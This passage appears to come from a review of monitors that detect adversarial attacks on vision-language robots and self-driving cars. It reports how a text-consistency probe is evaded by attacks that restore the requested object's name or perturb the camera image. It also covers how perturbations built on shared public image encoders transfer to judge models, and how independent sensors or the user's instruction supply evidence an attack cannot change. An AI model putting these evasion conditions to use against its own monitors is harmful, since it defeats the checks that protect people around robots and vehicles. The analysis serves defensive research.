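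The probe's AUC was 0.996 when an attacker only replaced the object named in the plan. It fell to 0.493, no better than guessing, when the attacker also put the correct object's name back into the text, although this attack disrupted the robot just as much.

Attacks on the camera image evaded the probe even though they weren't designed to. The probe's AUC never exceeded 0.692 at perturbation budgets from 2 to 32. Trinh and colleagues explain that the plan and the action depend on the same altered image features, so they shift together and stay consistent.

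That is probably only part of the explanation. Half of the probe's score depends on whether the plan names the same object as the instruction, and an attack on the image can't change the instruction. The perturbed image changed the wording of the plans but left their meaning fairly similar. A plan can still name the tomato sauce correctly while the arm fails to pick it up. In that case the probe compares a reliable reference, the instruction, with a plan that the attack didn't need to change.

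Trinh and colleagues also tested a signal based on how unusual the robot's movements were. Used alone against a stronger image attack, it flagged 19.8% of attacked episodes and 3.5% of clean ones, while the text probe flagged 4.2% and 3.7%. The movements therefore carried some information that the plan did not. The paper's main conclusion, that no combination of the two signals raised the robot's success rate, is less informative because the researchers counted every flagged episode as a failure. Under that rule, a monitor could not have raised the success rate even if it had stopped the robot before it did damage.

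The same problem affects the monitor for driving. If both the car and the judge classify an altered billboard as a real stop sign, the judge labels stopping as the right action, the car stops, and there is no mismatch. Adejumo and colleagues also estimated the car's motion from the video. A real car could measure its motion independently with wheel sensors, but the judgement about what it should do would still depend on the camera.

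Using a different model as the judge helps only if the attack doesn't transfer to it. *Toward Inherently Robust VLMs Against Visual Perception Attacks* (2025) reports that fine-tuned vision-language models lost much less accuracy than a standard classifier on attacks absent from their training, but the attackers had no access to the models. *Breaking the weakest link to evade vision language models* (2026) describes a perturbation, computed with knowledge of a model's image encoder, that makes the model mistake a military tank for an ambulance. Since many systems use the same public encoders, an attacker can prepare such an image without knowing which system will receive it. A judge that uses the same encoder as the attacked model would therefore add little protection.

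So the judge needs evidence that the attack has not altered and must contradict to succeed. The user's instruction can provide this. *TRAP* (2026) describes patches that redirect a robot by changing its written reasoning, and a defence that compares the new plan with the original instruction. If the attacker wants the robot to fetch an object other than the one requested, the plan may have to name that object. For robots that mark the target with a box instead of naming it, the defence relies on a separate object detector, which the patch might also fool.

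Another sensor can also meet both conditions, as the wheel sensor does for PercepGuard. *Development of Vision-Language Model-based GNSS Spoofing Detection for Autonomous Vehicle Navigation* (2026) describes a model that compares a car's satellite position with its front camera images, speed, acceleration and rate of turn. An attacker who fakes the satellite signal to suggest a wrong turn does not change the other measurements, so they contradict the false position.

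A stop sign with stickers is a harder case, because a car's speed and position give little information about what is on a sign. A map that lists the sign would be independent evidence if it was up to date and wasn't built from pictures of the altered sign.
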